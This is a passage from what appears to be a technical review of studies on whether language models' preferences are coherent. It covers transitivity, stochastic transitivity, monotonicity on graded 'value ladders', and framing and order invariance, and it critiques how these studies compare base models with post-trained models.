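Current post-trained models do very well on this test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They used four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. Each set had 136 to 168 outcomes. Accuracy on the held-out 5% of pairs averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. They took each model's most probable answer instead of sampling, so sharpening alone could not have raised the score.

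However, many of the comparisons were easy. The outcomes about saving lives combined a group with a number, such as 1 or 1,000 Buddhists, and within each group the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number. Average accuracy was highest for religions (0.986), where the numbers went up to 1,000, and lowest for policies (0.921), which had no numbers. Zhou and Ackerman also report that the models passed transitivity checks, but give no figures.

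They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the outcome.

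Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% interval of 48.7 to 53.6. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. Entries written after a direct appeal for maximum effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one, so the judges could detect differences in quality. Offering a harmful outcome lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt with no sponsor. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate for preferred outcomes, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays.

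They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the outcomes motivate a model. The result supports this conclusion for these writing tasks. But a model that had learned to adjust its effort only when a user asked would produce the same null result whatever its preferences were, and those preferences might still affect its actions elsewhere. In a comparison of training stages, an increase in held-out accuracy shows only that a ranking predicts the model's choices better, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the model acts on the ranking.

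### Transitive choices that depend on the menu

The economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster ran a broader set of tests for *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* in June 2026. Twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The transitivity score was based on which investment a model preferred in each pair, after averaging over both orders of presentation. The paper's text reports scores from 0.957 to 1.000, but its results table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate that model's preferences from 25 sampled answers per question, so some of its cycles may be sampling errors on pairs where its preference was weak.

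The paper uses "base models" to mean models before Buchanan and Foster's own fine-tuning. None of the twelve is a pretrained-only checkpoint. The Gemma, Llama and Ministral models are instruction-tuned, and the two Qwen3 models are Alibaba's post-trained releases. The study therefore can't show whether the developers' post-training made the models more transitive.

All twelve models scored lower on independence of irrelevant alternatives than on transitivity. This condition requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third option joins the menu. If the town's model favours the library over the pool by 3 to 2, adding a proposal that is clearly worse than both should leave those odds at 3 to 2. Buchanan and Foster added an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two, and scored the result as

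I = 2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two. A score of 1 means no change. The averages ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15.

This index has the opposite problem from a cycle count, because sharpening lowers it. Multiplying every log-odds by 3 multiplies D by 3. The paper links the low scores to position bias, but the strength of the preferences may explain part of the pattern. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model's log-odds respond to a difference in utility. Among the seven models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest response and the highest independence score, and Gemma 4 31B had the strongest response and the lowest score. The other models followed the same order, except Gemma 2 9B.

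A fine-tuning experiment by Buchanan and Foster gives more direct evidence. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same attitude to risk, with target log-odds scales of 1, 2 and 4. As the scale increased, the independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496, while transitivity stayed at 1.000. Multiplying the first copy's log-odds by 4 could not have lowered its score below about 0.79, so the copy trained at scale 4 must also have reacted more to the third option relative to its scale. A training stage that only scaled up a model's log-odds would therefore make it look more coherent in a count of sampled cycles but less coherent on the independence score.

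### Strong stochastic transitivity

Majority choices show only which option a model is more likely to choose, and a stricter test also uses the probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C, each with a probability of at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C with a probability of at least one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that this is transitivity of the majority preference. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. The moderate version roughly requires it to be at least as high as the smaller. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

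For example, if the model picks the library over the pool with probability 0.8 and the pool over the bus line with probability 0.6, the strong condition requires it to pick the library over the bus line with probability at least 0.8. A probability of 0.7 would meet the moderate condition, and 0.55 would meet only the weak one.

The strong condition follows from a simple model of noisy choice. Suppose each outcome has a fixed score, and the agent adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score and picks the higher total. The probability of choosing the higher-scoring outcome then depends only on the gap between the scores and never falls as the gap grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either.

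*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) stresses that the noise must be identically distributed as well as independent, and uses dice with different averages and spreads as a counterexample. The Thurstonian model can also violate the strong condition, because it gives each outcome its own standard deviation. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the model picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% of the time and A over C 74% of the time. The strong condition requires A to be picked over C at least 92% of the time. The model's majority choices still follow the order of the means. A violation of the strong condition therefore doesn't rule out a Thurstonian utility function.

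Violations of the condition also occur outside language models. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the condition as very demanding because most models of random choice do not satisfy it and many experiments have refuted it.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared under four prompt wordings, in both orders and with random letters as labels. For each triad, the researchers measured how far the third probability fell short of the strong condition, then averaged the shortfalls.

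Estimates from a limited number of samples will show some shortfall even when the condition holds. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the gap between the two items' overall win rates. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with the one they observed. For every model, the observed shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations, including when they analysed each wording and order separately.

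The excess varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical excess was 0.0002, which is negligible in practice. For Olmo 3 7B Think on the self-driving car dilemmas, it was 0.092, so the average triad fell short by nine percentage points more than the simulations predicted.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the violations. This conclusion is too strong for the smallest violations, because their test uses win rates in place of the underlying scores. Their derivation justifies this only when the scores cluster around their average. The larger violations are more convincing. In one triad, which breaks even the weak condition, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather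 than the athlete.

They suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer, so the combined choices can form cycles, much as in Condorcet's paradox. A statistical model with up to five rankings generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

Several rankings can't fully explain the excess shortfall, though. The method found only one ranking for Olmo 3 on half-lives, where the excess shortfall was 0.077, and only one for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, where it was 0.033. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look the same as several rankings. In the factual tasks, the different rankings may reflect patchy knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its inferred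 rankings and forty-first in the most common one.

All seven models were post-trained, so the study shows that violations remain after post-training, but not whether post-training reduced or increased them. Olmo 3 7B Think had the largest excess in all four tasks. Its earlier checkpoints (Base, Think-SFT and Think-DPO) are public, so a researcher could run the same test on them. The comparison would have to account for sharpening, because it changes the size of a violation, though it can't change whether the strong condition holds. For example, multiplying the log-odds by 3 shrinks the gap between probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 from 0.10 to 0.06, and widens the gap between 0.6 and 0.52 from 0.08 to 0.21.

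### How a model can pass one test and fail another

Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.8 and A over C with probability 0.6. Its majority choices are transitive, so a utility function can predict all three. But strong stochastic transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.9. If a researcher samples each choice once, the answers form a cycle 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

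Averages can also hide cycles among close alternatives. Suppose 150 outcomes fall into 50 groups of three, and a model always ranks the groups in the same order but its choices within each group form a cycle. Every outcome is then part of a cycle, yet a utility function could correctly predict 99.6% of the 11,175 pairs, since it has to get only one pair per group wrong. Only about one triad in 11,000 would be a cycle. A high score on randomly selected pairs mostly shows that the model can rank outcomes that are far apart.

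In the investment study, measured consistency depended heavily on the mix of pairs. Buchanan and Foster had seven models compare pairs in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, but it happened in 42% of comparisons where the model found the two investments about equally attractive.

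### Why a score near its ceiling can't rank stages

Suppose transitivity is 0.98 after DPO and 0.99 after RLVR. On 200 triads, that means four cycles after DPO and two after RLVR, a difference that could easily be chance. Small changes to the prompt can shift transitivity by more than this. In the investment study, rewording the question moved the transitivity of Ministral 3 8B between 0.893 and 0.994.

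Transitivity can also barely change, or even fall, when a model's preferences come to fit a utility function better. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on log-odds calculated from a utility function, so this stage, unlike standard post-training, directly rewarded consistency across questions. They trained one version to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be more averse to it. In both versions, the share of variation in the log-odds explained by their utility formula rose from 0.89 to more than 0.99. Transitivity rose from 0.994 to 1.000 in the first version and fell from 0.994 to 0.958 in the second.

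A ceiling on the score also makes whichever training stage comes first look more effective than the later ones. If the base model scores 0.80 and SFT raises this to 0.99, the test can detect the effect of SFT but has almost no room to show a further gain from DPO or RLVR. A flat score after SFT would therefore not show that the later stages added nothing.

A better comparison includes enough close pairs to keep every checkpoint below the ceiling, and reports results separately for close and distant pairs. Selecting pairs on which only the final model is nearly indifferent would bias the comparison, because that model would face a harder test than the others. To reduce this bias, researchers can draw an equal number of close pairs from each checkpoint and test every checkpoint on all of them.

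## A base model and its post-trained version on graded outcomes

Graded versions of a single outcome form close pairs that don't have to be selected using any model's answers. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) used such outcomes to test a base model alongside post-trained ones. A model passes a test if it never becomes less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves. GLM-4.5's base model passed 10.1% of the tests, and the finished hybrid model passed 79.5%. The researchers scored the two models differently, which alone could produce a wide gap, so these results are weaker evidence that post-training adds coherence than they appear.

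### Ladders of seven outcomes

The outcomes come from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used to fit utilities. Ajayi and colleagues kept those that can vary in degree and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome therefore has a ladder of seven tiers, from T1 (worst) to T7 (best), with the original at T4. In one ladder, a person is happy for ten minutes at T4, feels only a flicker of contentment at T1, and is happier than ever before at T7.

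GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 preferred the better tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven tiers in the intended order. They also dropped ladders with strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the intended quality. This last check was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it, and the researchers let another 115 through this check as inconclusive, so some neighbouring tiers may be hard to tell apart. After all the checks, 100 ladders remained, 29 of them about US politics.

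Each model must choose between each tier and each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects, such as one alligator being saved from death. It makes each choice 20 times, ten in each order, and the tier's win rate is the share of answers that favour it. The seven win rates against one statement form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves. The study's main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one tier to the next.

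A fall in the win rate against the alligator from one tier to the next can reveal a cycle among majority choices, but only if it crosses one half. For example, if a model prefers T4 to T3, T3 to the alligator and the alligator to T4, no utility function fits its choices. If the win rate instead drops from 0.9 at T4 to 0.8 at T5, the curve still fails to rise with the tiers, but the model prefers both tiers to the alligator. This drop violates strong stochastic transitivity if the model prefers T5 to T4 in a direct comparison. MINT's slides, *Incoherent Values?*, show the GLM-4.5 hybrid failing the alligator comparison, with falls from T3 to T4 and from T6 to T7.

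The post-trained models met that condition, choosing the better tier in 90.8% to 99.4% of direct comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues did not run these comparisons on the base model because they had no suitable hardware at the time. It is therefore still unclear whether a fall in one of the base model's curves contradicts its own ranking of the tiers.

### The base model comes last on two measures and second on two others

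| Measure | Base | Hybrid, reasoning off | Hybrid, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone curves | 10.1% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Held-out AUC | 0.794 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Held-out AUC with tier labels shuffled | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.693 |

Isotonic R² measures how closely a curve follows the nearest curve that never changes direction. It is 1 for a perfect fit and stays high if the dips are small. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test measures the trend by checking whether higher tiers win significantly more often than lower ones. The GLM-4.5 base model ranked second among the study's 16 model configurations on both measures, but last on strict monotonicity and AUC.

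The trend test, which detects only increases, found one in 87.4% of the base model's curves. The paper's supplement therefore can't be right about most of them when it interprets the model's high R² and low monotonicity as a strong trend in the wrong direction. The supplement's reason is that this R² is also high for curves that fall steadily.

To calculate the AUC, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a regression to 80% of the tier–statement pairs in each ladder:

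log-odds of choosing the tier = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c,

where t is the tier number and γ_c allows for how hard statement c is to beat. They then predicted the remaining pairs. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn answer favouring a tier had a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn answer favouring a statement, so guessing would score 0.5. For the base model, the true tier labels gave 0.794 and shuffled labels gave 0.592. The improvement was significant in 99 of the 100 ladders, so the base model's choices clearly depend on the tier.

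The base model's lower AUC doesn't show that it orders the tiers less well, because AUC also rises with sharpening, which moves choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If a model chooses the tier with probability 0.6 in half of the pairs and 0.4 in the rest, a perfect forecast of those probabilities has an AUC of only 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the ranking of pairs is the same, but the maximum AUC is 0.9.

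### Ties pass the test

Strict monotonicity requires each win rate to be at least as high as the one before. Despite the name, equal win rates are allowed, so even a completely flat curve meets the condition. How often win rates are equal depends on how the researcher scores the model.

The study lists temperature 0 for the post-trained models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a model at this setting always chooses its most probable token. In theory it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, though the load on a provider's servers can cause small variations. Ten repeats in one order therefore tend to give ten identical answers, so most win rates should be 0, 0.5 or 1. With only three likely values, a seven-tier curve is bound to contain ties. The researchers instead scored the base model by log-probability, which can distinguish 0.450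 from 0.449.

The first row gives a hypothetical model's probability of choosing each tier over the alligator, which is the same whichever option comes first. The second row gives the same model's scores based on its most probable answer.

| Scoring | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 | 0.510 | 0.540 | 0.570 | Fails |
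| Win rate at temperature 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |

The probabilities fail the monotonicity test because they drop by 0.001 between T2 and T3, although their isotonic R² is above 0.9999. The win rates pass with five ties. Many small dips would produce the combination of low strict monotonicity and high R² seen in the GLM-4.5 base model.

The pass rates a model could get by luck also differ. If seven continuous scores are in random order, the chance that they never fall from one tier to the next is 1 in 5,040, or 0.02%. If a model instead gave a random but fixed answer to each of the 14 prompts behind a curve (seven tiers in two orders), about 3% of its curves would pass. A model that always answered "A" would pass every time, because its win rate would be exactly 0.5 at all seven tiers.

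Requiring the win rate to rise at every step would reverse the result. A model with perfectly repeatable answers would score zero, because its win rate can take only three values and so can't rise six times. The base model would keep most of its 10.1% if its scores rarely tie.

A flat curve can be coherent. A model that would always save the alligator, however happy the person became, has a win rate of 0 at every tier, but its choices still fit a utility function. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) handles this case better in a test of how nine models respond to rising stakes. Its monotonicity condition also lets a model's choice stay constant, but rates near one half lower a separate decisiveness score. A model that always saved the alligator would do much better on such a score than one that always answered "A".

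Claude Opus 4.6's results show how much flat curves can affect monotonicity scores. With reasoning on, it had the highest strict monotonicity in the value-ladder study, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves must therefore have counted as monotonic without a significant upward trend. Ties may also explain some of the differences between subjects. With reasoning off, average monotonicity ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species, though these subjects had only three and four ladders. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would have affected all subjects equally, but noise causes fewer drops in a curve when a model strongly favors one option.

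The trend test has a different flaw, which is that it treats repeated answers as independent. Suppose a model answers "A" to 13 of the 14 prompts, and "B" only when the best tier is in second place. Its win rate is 0.5 for six tiers and 1 for the best tier. Counting ten identical answers per prompt gives a p-value of about 0.005, but counting each prompt once gives about 0.22. The hybrid's 79.1% is therefore probably too high. But flat curves at 0 or 1 also lower this percentage, even though they aren't incoherent, so the base model's higher percentage doesn't show greater coherence either.

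### What the supplement leaves out

The supplement describes the base model's scoring only as "Log-probability scoring", with an output limit of one token. It explains how to turn 20 answers into a win rate, but not how to turn log-probabilities into one. The trend test and the AUC both require counts of wins and losses, so the researchers must have converted the log-probabilities into counts. They could have treated the probabilities as fractional counts, rounded them, or simulated answers from them.

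The published figures imply that the base model's win rates took finer values than 0, 0.5 and 1, which made the test harder to pass. If the researchers had recorded only the more probable letter in each order, the base model's win rates would also have been limited to those three values. Any curve that failed despite a significant upward trend would then contain both a drop and a rise of at least 0.5, so its isotonic R² could be at most 0.917, whether the fitted curve rises or falls. At least 77.3% of the base model's curves were of this kind, since 87.4% had the trend and only 10.1% passed. Even if all the others had an R² of 1, the average would be at most 0.936, which is below the reported 0.964.

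This makes the scoring difference a serious rival explanation for the 69-point gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from scoring. The base model's curves might still fall more often than the hybrid's if both were scored the same way.

### Reasoning in GPT-5.4

Comparing the same model with reasoning off and on avoids mixing log-probabilities with sampled answers. Strict monotonicity was higher with reasoning on in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, though the scores did not increase steadily with size.

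| Model | Strictly monotone, off → on | Upward trend, off → on | AUC, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 0.854 → 0.943 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 0.933 → 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 0.913 → 0.939 |

More curves passed, but fewer had a significant trend, as we would expect if reasoning made more of them flat. AUC also rose, but for Nano it rose by 0.064 even with shuffled tier labels, compared with 0.089 with the real ones. Much of Nano's gain therefore seems to come from its choices depending more predictably on the fixed statement, whatever the tier.

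The study's reported temperature of 0 for all of these runs is also doubtful. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning effort is "none" and otherwise returns an error. If the reasoning runs actually sampled their answers, they should have had fewer ties. That would make the test harder, so it can't explain the gains.

The limit on output length is more worrying. The study allowed 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for the standard model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that such a limit includes the hidden reasoning, so a model can run out before answering, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Ajayi and colleagues excluded answers they could not parse, so the gains may partly reflect which questions the models could finish within the limit. The prompt changed too, since the reasoning version told the models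 to take their time.

Other models, limited to 3,000 tokens, showed much smaller gains or none. Strict monotonicity rose from 76.0% to 80.1% in Opus 4.6 and from 71.9% to 74.0% in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, but it fell by 8.8 points in the GLM-4.5 hybrid. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably raise the score.

### Does the gap support the persona view?

MINT concludes that more post-training seems to make models more coherent. The slides also describe the GLM-4.5 result as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas and that post-training selects from them.

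A mixture of coherent personas should pass this test. Suppose the probability of choosing the tier rises from 0.1 at T1 to 0.5 at T7 for half of a base model's personas, and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the other half. The average then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. An average of curves that never fall also never falls, as long as the mixture stays the same. Condorcet's paradox requires voters who rank the options in different orders, but the researchers kept only ladders whose order should be uncontroversial.

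The persona view could still explain the failures if some characters preferred the worse tiers, or if each tier's wording changed which character seemed to be speaking. Fixing the character in every prompt would test both possibilities. The 10.1% alone is not evidence for either possibility over small fluctuations in the scores.

Even if post-training causes the gap, the comparison can't identify which stage is responsible. *GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai's technical report, describes how the company first trained expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, using SFT and then RL. Z.ai then trained the base model by SFT on millions of examples from those experts, which could pass on coherence the experts gained from RL. Even a checkpoint saved right after this later SFT would therefore not isolate the effect of SFT.

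The base model may not show what preferences were like before any instruction or reasoning training. Ajayi and colleagues describe it as pretraining-only, but Z.ai added instruction data and synthetic reasoning data in mid-training, before post-training began. Unless the checkpoint predates mid-training, it had already learned from some of the kinds of data used in post-training.

### What a matched rerun would need

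If the researchers saved the base model's letter probabilities for each order, they could check this without running the model again. They could record the more probable letter in each prompt, recalculate the win rates and apply the original test. If the base model's score rose close to 79.5%, the scoring difference would explain most of the gap. If it stayed low, the base model's most probable answers would themselves be poorly ordered. But a high score could also come from always choosing "A", so the researchers would have to report the share of curves that are flat at 0.5.

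A full rerun would score both models by letter probability. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this with 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, asking each model for a random whole number within a range. Ansari fixed the point where the answer begins, closed the reasoning block in the Qwen3 models and reported the total probability on valid answers. The prompt formats still did not match completely, because the base models received a text prompt with two worked examples and the tuned models received their chat template.

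Instruction tuning made the distribution less uniform in every pair of base and tuned models. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, Google's tuned Gemma 3 4B put essentially all of its probability on 17, while the base version was close to uniform. Choosing a number isn't the same as ranking outcomes, but if tuning concentrates preferences in a similar way, rounded win rates will tie more often after post-training.

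For GLM-4.5, the rerun should test the hybrid in both plain text and its chat template, with reasoning off. It should also report the total probability on the two letters, which the study does not give for the base model. It has to include the missing direct comparisons between tiers to check each model's curves against its own ranking. The original base-model run cost only about $228.

After adjusting for sharpening, the analysis should apply the same threshold to both models and ignore falls too small to matter. It should count falls that cross one half separately, because only these create cycles in majority choices. Running the same ladders on Olmo 3's checkpoints would show when in training any remaining gap between the models appears.

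## Measuring sensitivity to framing, option order and wording

Unlike the value ladders, which varied only the outcome, invariance tests keep the outcome fixed and change the phrasing or the order of the options. A February 2026 study ran such a test on most of the Olmo 3 lineage, but not on the base model. A model with no preferences at all can get a perfect score on the study's main measure, and on several others in this area.

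### Scoring consistency between gains and losses

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles. In one pair, option x pays $5,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while option y pays $3,500 for certain. The loss version has the same numbers, but the money is now a loss. A model that wants the highest average payoff takes x in the gain version, where x is worth $4,000, and y in the loss version, where x would cost $4,000. Its choice should therefore reverse. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the probabilities of choosing x in the two versions, then

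frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

With p(gain) = 0.9 and p(loss) = 0.3, the difference is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

Ge and colleagues also define decisiveness as the average of the larger of p and 1 − p. It is 0.5 for a model that picks at random and 1 for one that always makes the same choice. The table shows both scores for the $5,000 pair.

| Behaviour | p(gain) | p(loss) | Frame consistency | Decisiveness |
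|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best average payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the certain gain, gambles on the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin-flipper gets a perfect score because it has no preference that the frame could change. A base model that splits its probability evenly between the two letters would look unbiased for the same reason, and any preference it acquired in training could only lower its score. Some base models come close to an even spread when nothing favours any answer. When Ansari asked models for a random whole number, moving 6.3% of the OLMo 2 7B base model's probability would have made its distribution exactly even. Researchers should therefore report decisiveness alongside consistency, and interpret a high consistency score with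 a decisiveness near 0.5 as a lack of preference.

The score also doesn't strictly test invariance to description, because losing $5,000 and winning $5,000 are different outcomes. The last two rows of the table show the problem. A sufficiently risk-averse agent takes the certain amount in both versions and scores 0, even though a utility function over money can fully explain its choices. An agent that plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, the classic human pattern, scores 1. If the two versions described the same outcomes in different words, the right formula would be 1 − |p(gain) − p(loss)|, and the example above would score 0.4 instead of 0.8.

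Option order can also distort the frame consistency score. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the researcher computes the score separately for each order, the model picks x in both versions or in neither, and it scores 0. If the researcher averages the two orders first, the probability of picking x becomes 0.5 in both versions, and the model scores 1. The published formula averages over conditions that include the order, so a strong position bias would also appear as sensitivity to framing. Order consistency is scored separately, as 1 minus the average change in a choice probability when the options swap places.

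Sharpening can raise or lower frame consistency. Multiplying the log-odds by 3 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.999 and 0.07, which raises the score from 0.80 to 0.93. The same sharpening lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.58 for a model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55, which leans toward x in both versions. Small samples, by contrast, always favour decisive models, because a fully decisive model's answers don't vary by chance. With ten answers per condition, as in this study, a model that picks either option with equal probability would score about 0.82 on average because of this noise, with a measured decisiveness of 0.62.

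### Three human biases before and after instruction tuning

The first well-known comparison of base and tuned models on this kind of test came from Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*. They borrowed three experiments from psychology:

- The certainty effect is a pull toward sure things. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but switch to the $3,000 when both chances are four times as high and it becomes certain. Expected utility theory rules out this switch.
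- The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior product makes people switch to the product it most resembles. This violates the independence condition that Buchanan and Foster tested with investments.
- Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a believable conclusion, but the argument is invalid.

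For the first two biases, the bias score is the share of choices that go to the target option (the one the bias should favour) when the biasing feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. For belief bias, the score compares accuracy on arguments where belief supports the right answer with accuracy on arguments about made-up objects. The table shows each base model followed by its tuned versions. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had instruction tuning, and text-davinci-003 also had RLHF.

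| Model | Certainty effect | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
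| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or amplify these biases. The tuned models had higher bias scores in most comparisons. Most differences were statistically significant, but the T5 difference on the certainty effect was not.

The base models' low scores, however, are weak evidence of unbiased preferences. In the decoy tests, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, regardless of the product. The researchers used every order of the options, so the target came last in half of the two-product questions and a third of the three-product questions. Always choosing the last option therefore gives a score of 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, close to the observed −0.15 and −0.17. Choosing at random gives the same score, so the neutral score for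 a model that ignores the products is −0.17 rather than zero.

The researchers also collected answers differently from the two kinds of model. The tuned models wrote their answers. For the base models, the researchers measured the likelihood of each candidate answer and corrected for how likely that answer was after the bare word "Answer:". Most comparisons used no worked examples. When the researchers added a few that showed only the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral Instruct scored without examples. Mistral Instruct's score also rose with examples, so a gap may remain, but the original comparison had partly measured whether base Mistral recognised the task. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

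The rise from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 looks like an effect of RLHF, but OpenAI did not publish enough about these models to rule out other causes. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.20 on the certainty effect, against 0.43 for text-davinci-003, so later training did not keep increasing this bias. But GPT-4 did worse than text-davinci-003 on the decoy test with the more expensive target, scoring 0.38 against 0.00.

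### Paraphrases and related questions about values

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, also found base models more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. They compared large base models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B, with their fine-tuned versions. They measured how far the probabilities of the answer letters moved between versions of a question, rather than counting answers. A score of zero means no movement, and the maximum with two possible answers is about 0.46.

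Across related questions on one topic, the answers of Llama 3's base model varied less than those of its fine-tuned version, with average scores of 0.12 and 0.19. The base model's scores also differed less between topics, ranging from 0.07 to 0.20, while the fine-tuned model scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Across paraphrases of a single question, the base models' answers again varied less, except for Llama 3, whose fine-tuned version was more consistent.

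This measure has the coin-flipper problem too. Moore and colleagues used probabilities rather than sampled answers so that a model split evenly on every question would count as consistent, while one that gave opposite answers with full confidence would not. That is sensible for measuring whether beliefs are stable, but it favours weak opinions. The stated maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in natural logarithms. On that scale, a model that gave "support" a probability of 2/3 on half of the questions and 1/3 on the other half would score about 0.12, whereas a model that moved between 95% and 5% would score 0.38 for the same number of changed answers. Llama 3's base model could therefore have changed its most likely answer on half of the questions and still had the same average score.

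The narrow spread of the base model's scores fits this explanation, since a model with weak opinions on everything would look about equally consistent on every topic. But a base model with moderate, stable opinions could produce the same pattern. Reporting the average probability of the preferred answer alongside the movement would help distinguish between these explanations.

A high score on a topic doesn't always indicate a fault. The euthanasia questions ask whether euthanasia should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone can consistently answer yes to both, although the scoring counts one as support and the other as opposition. The paraphrase results are a cleaner test, because two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. On that test, the strongest pair of models in the comparison showed the opposite pattern.

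### Reasoning models and conversational models

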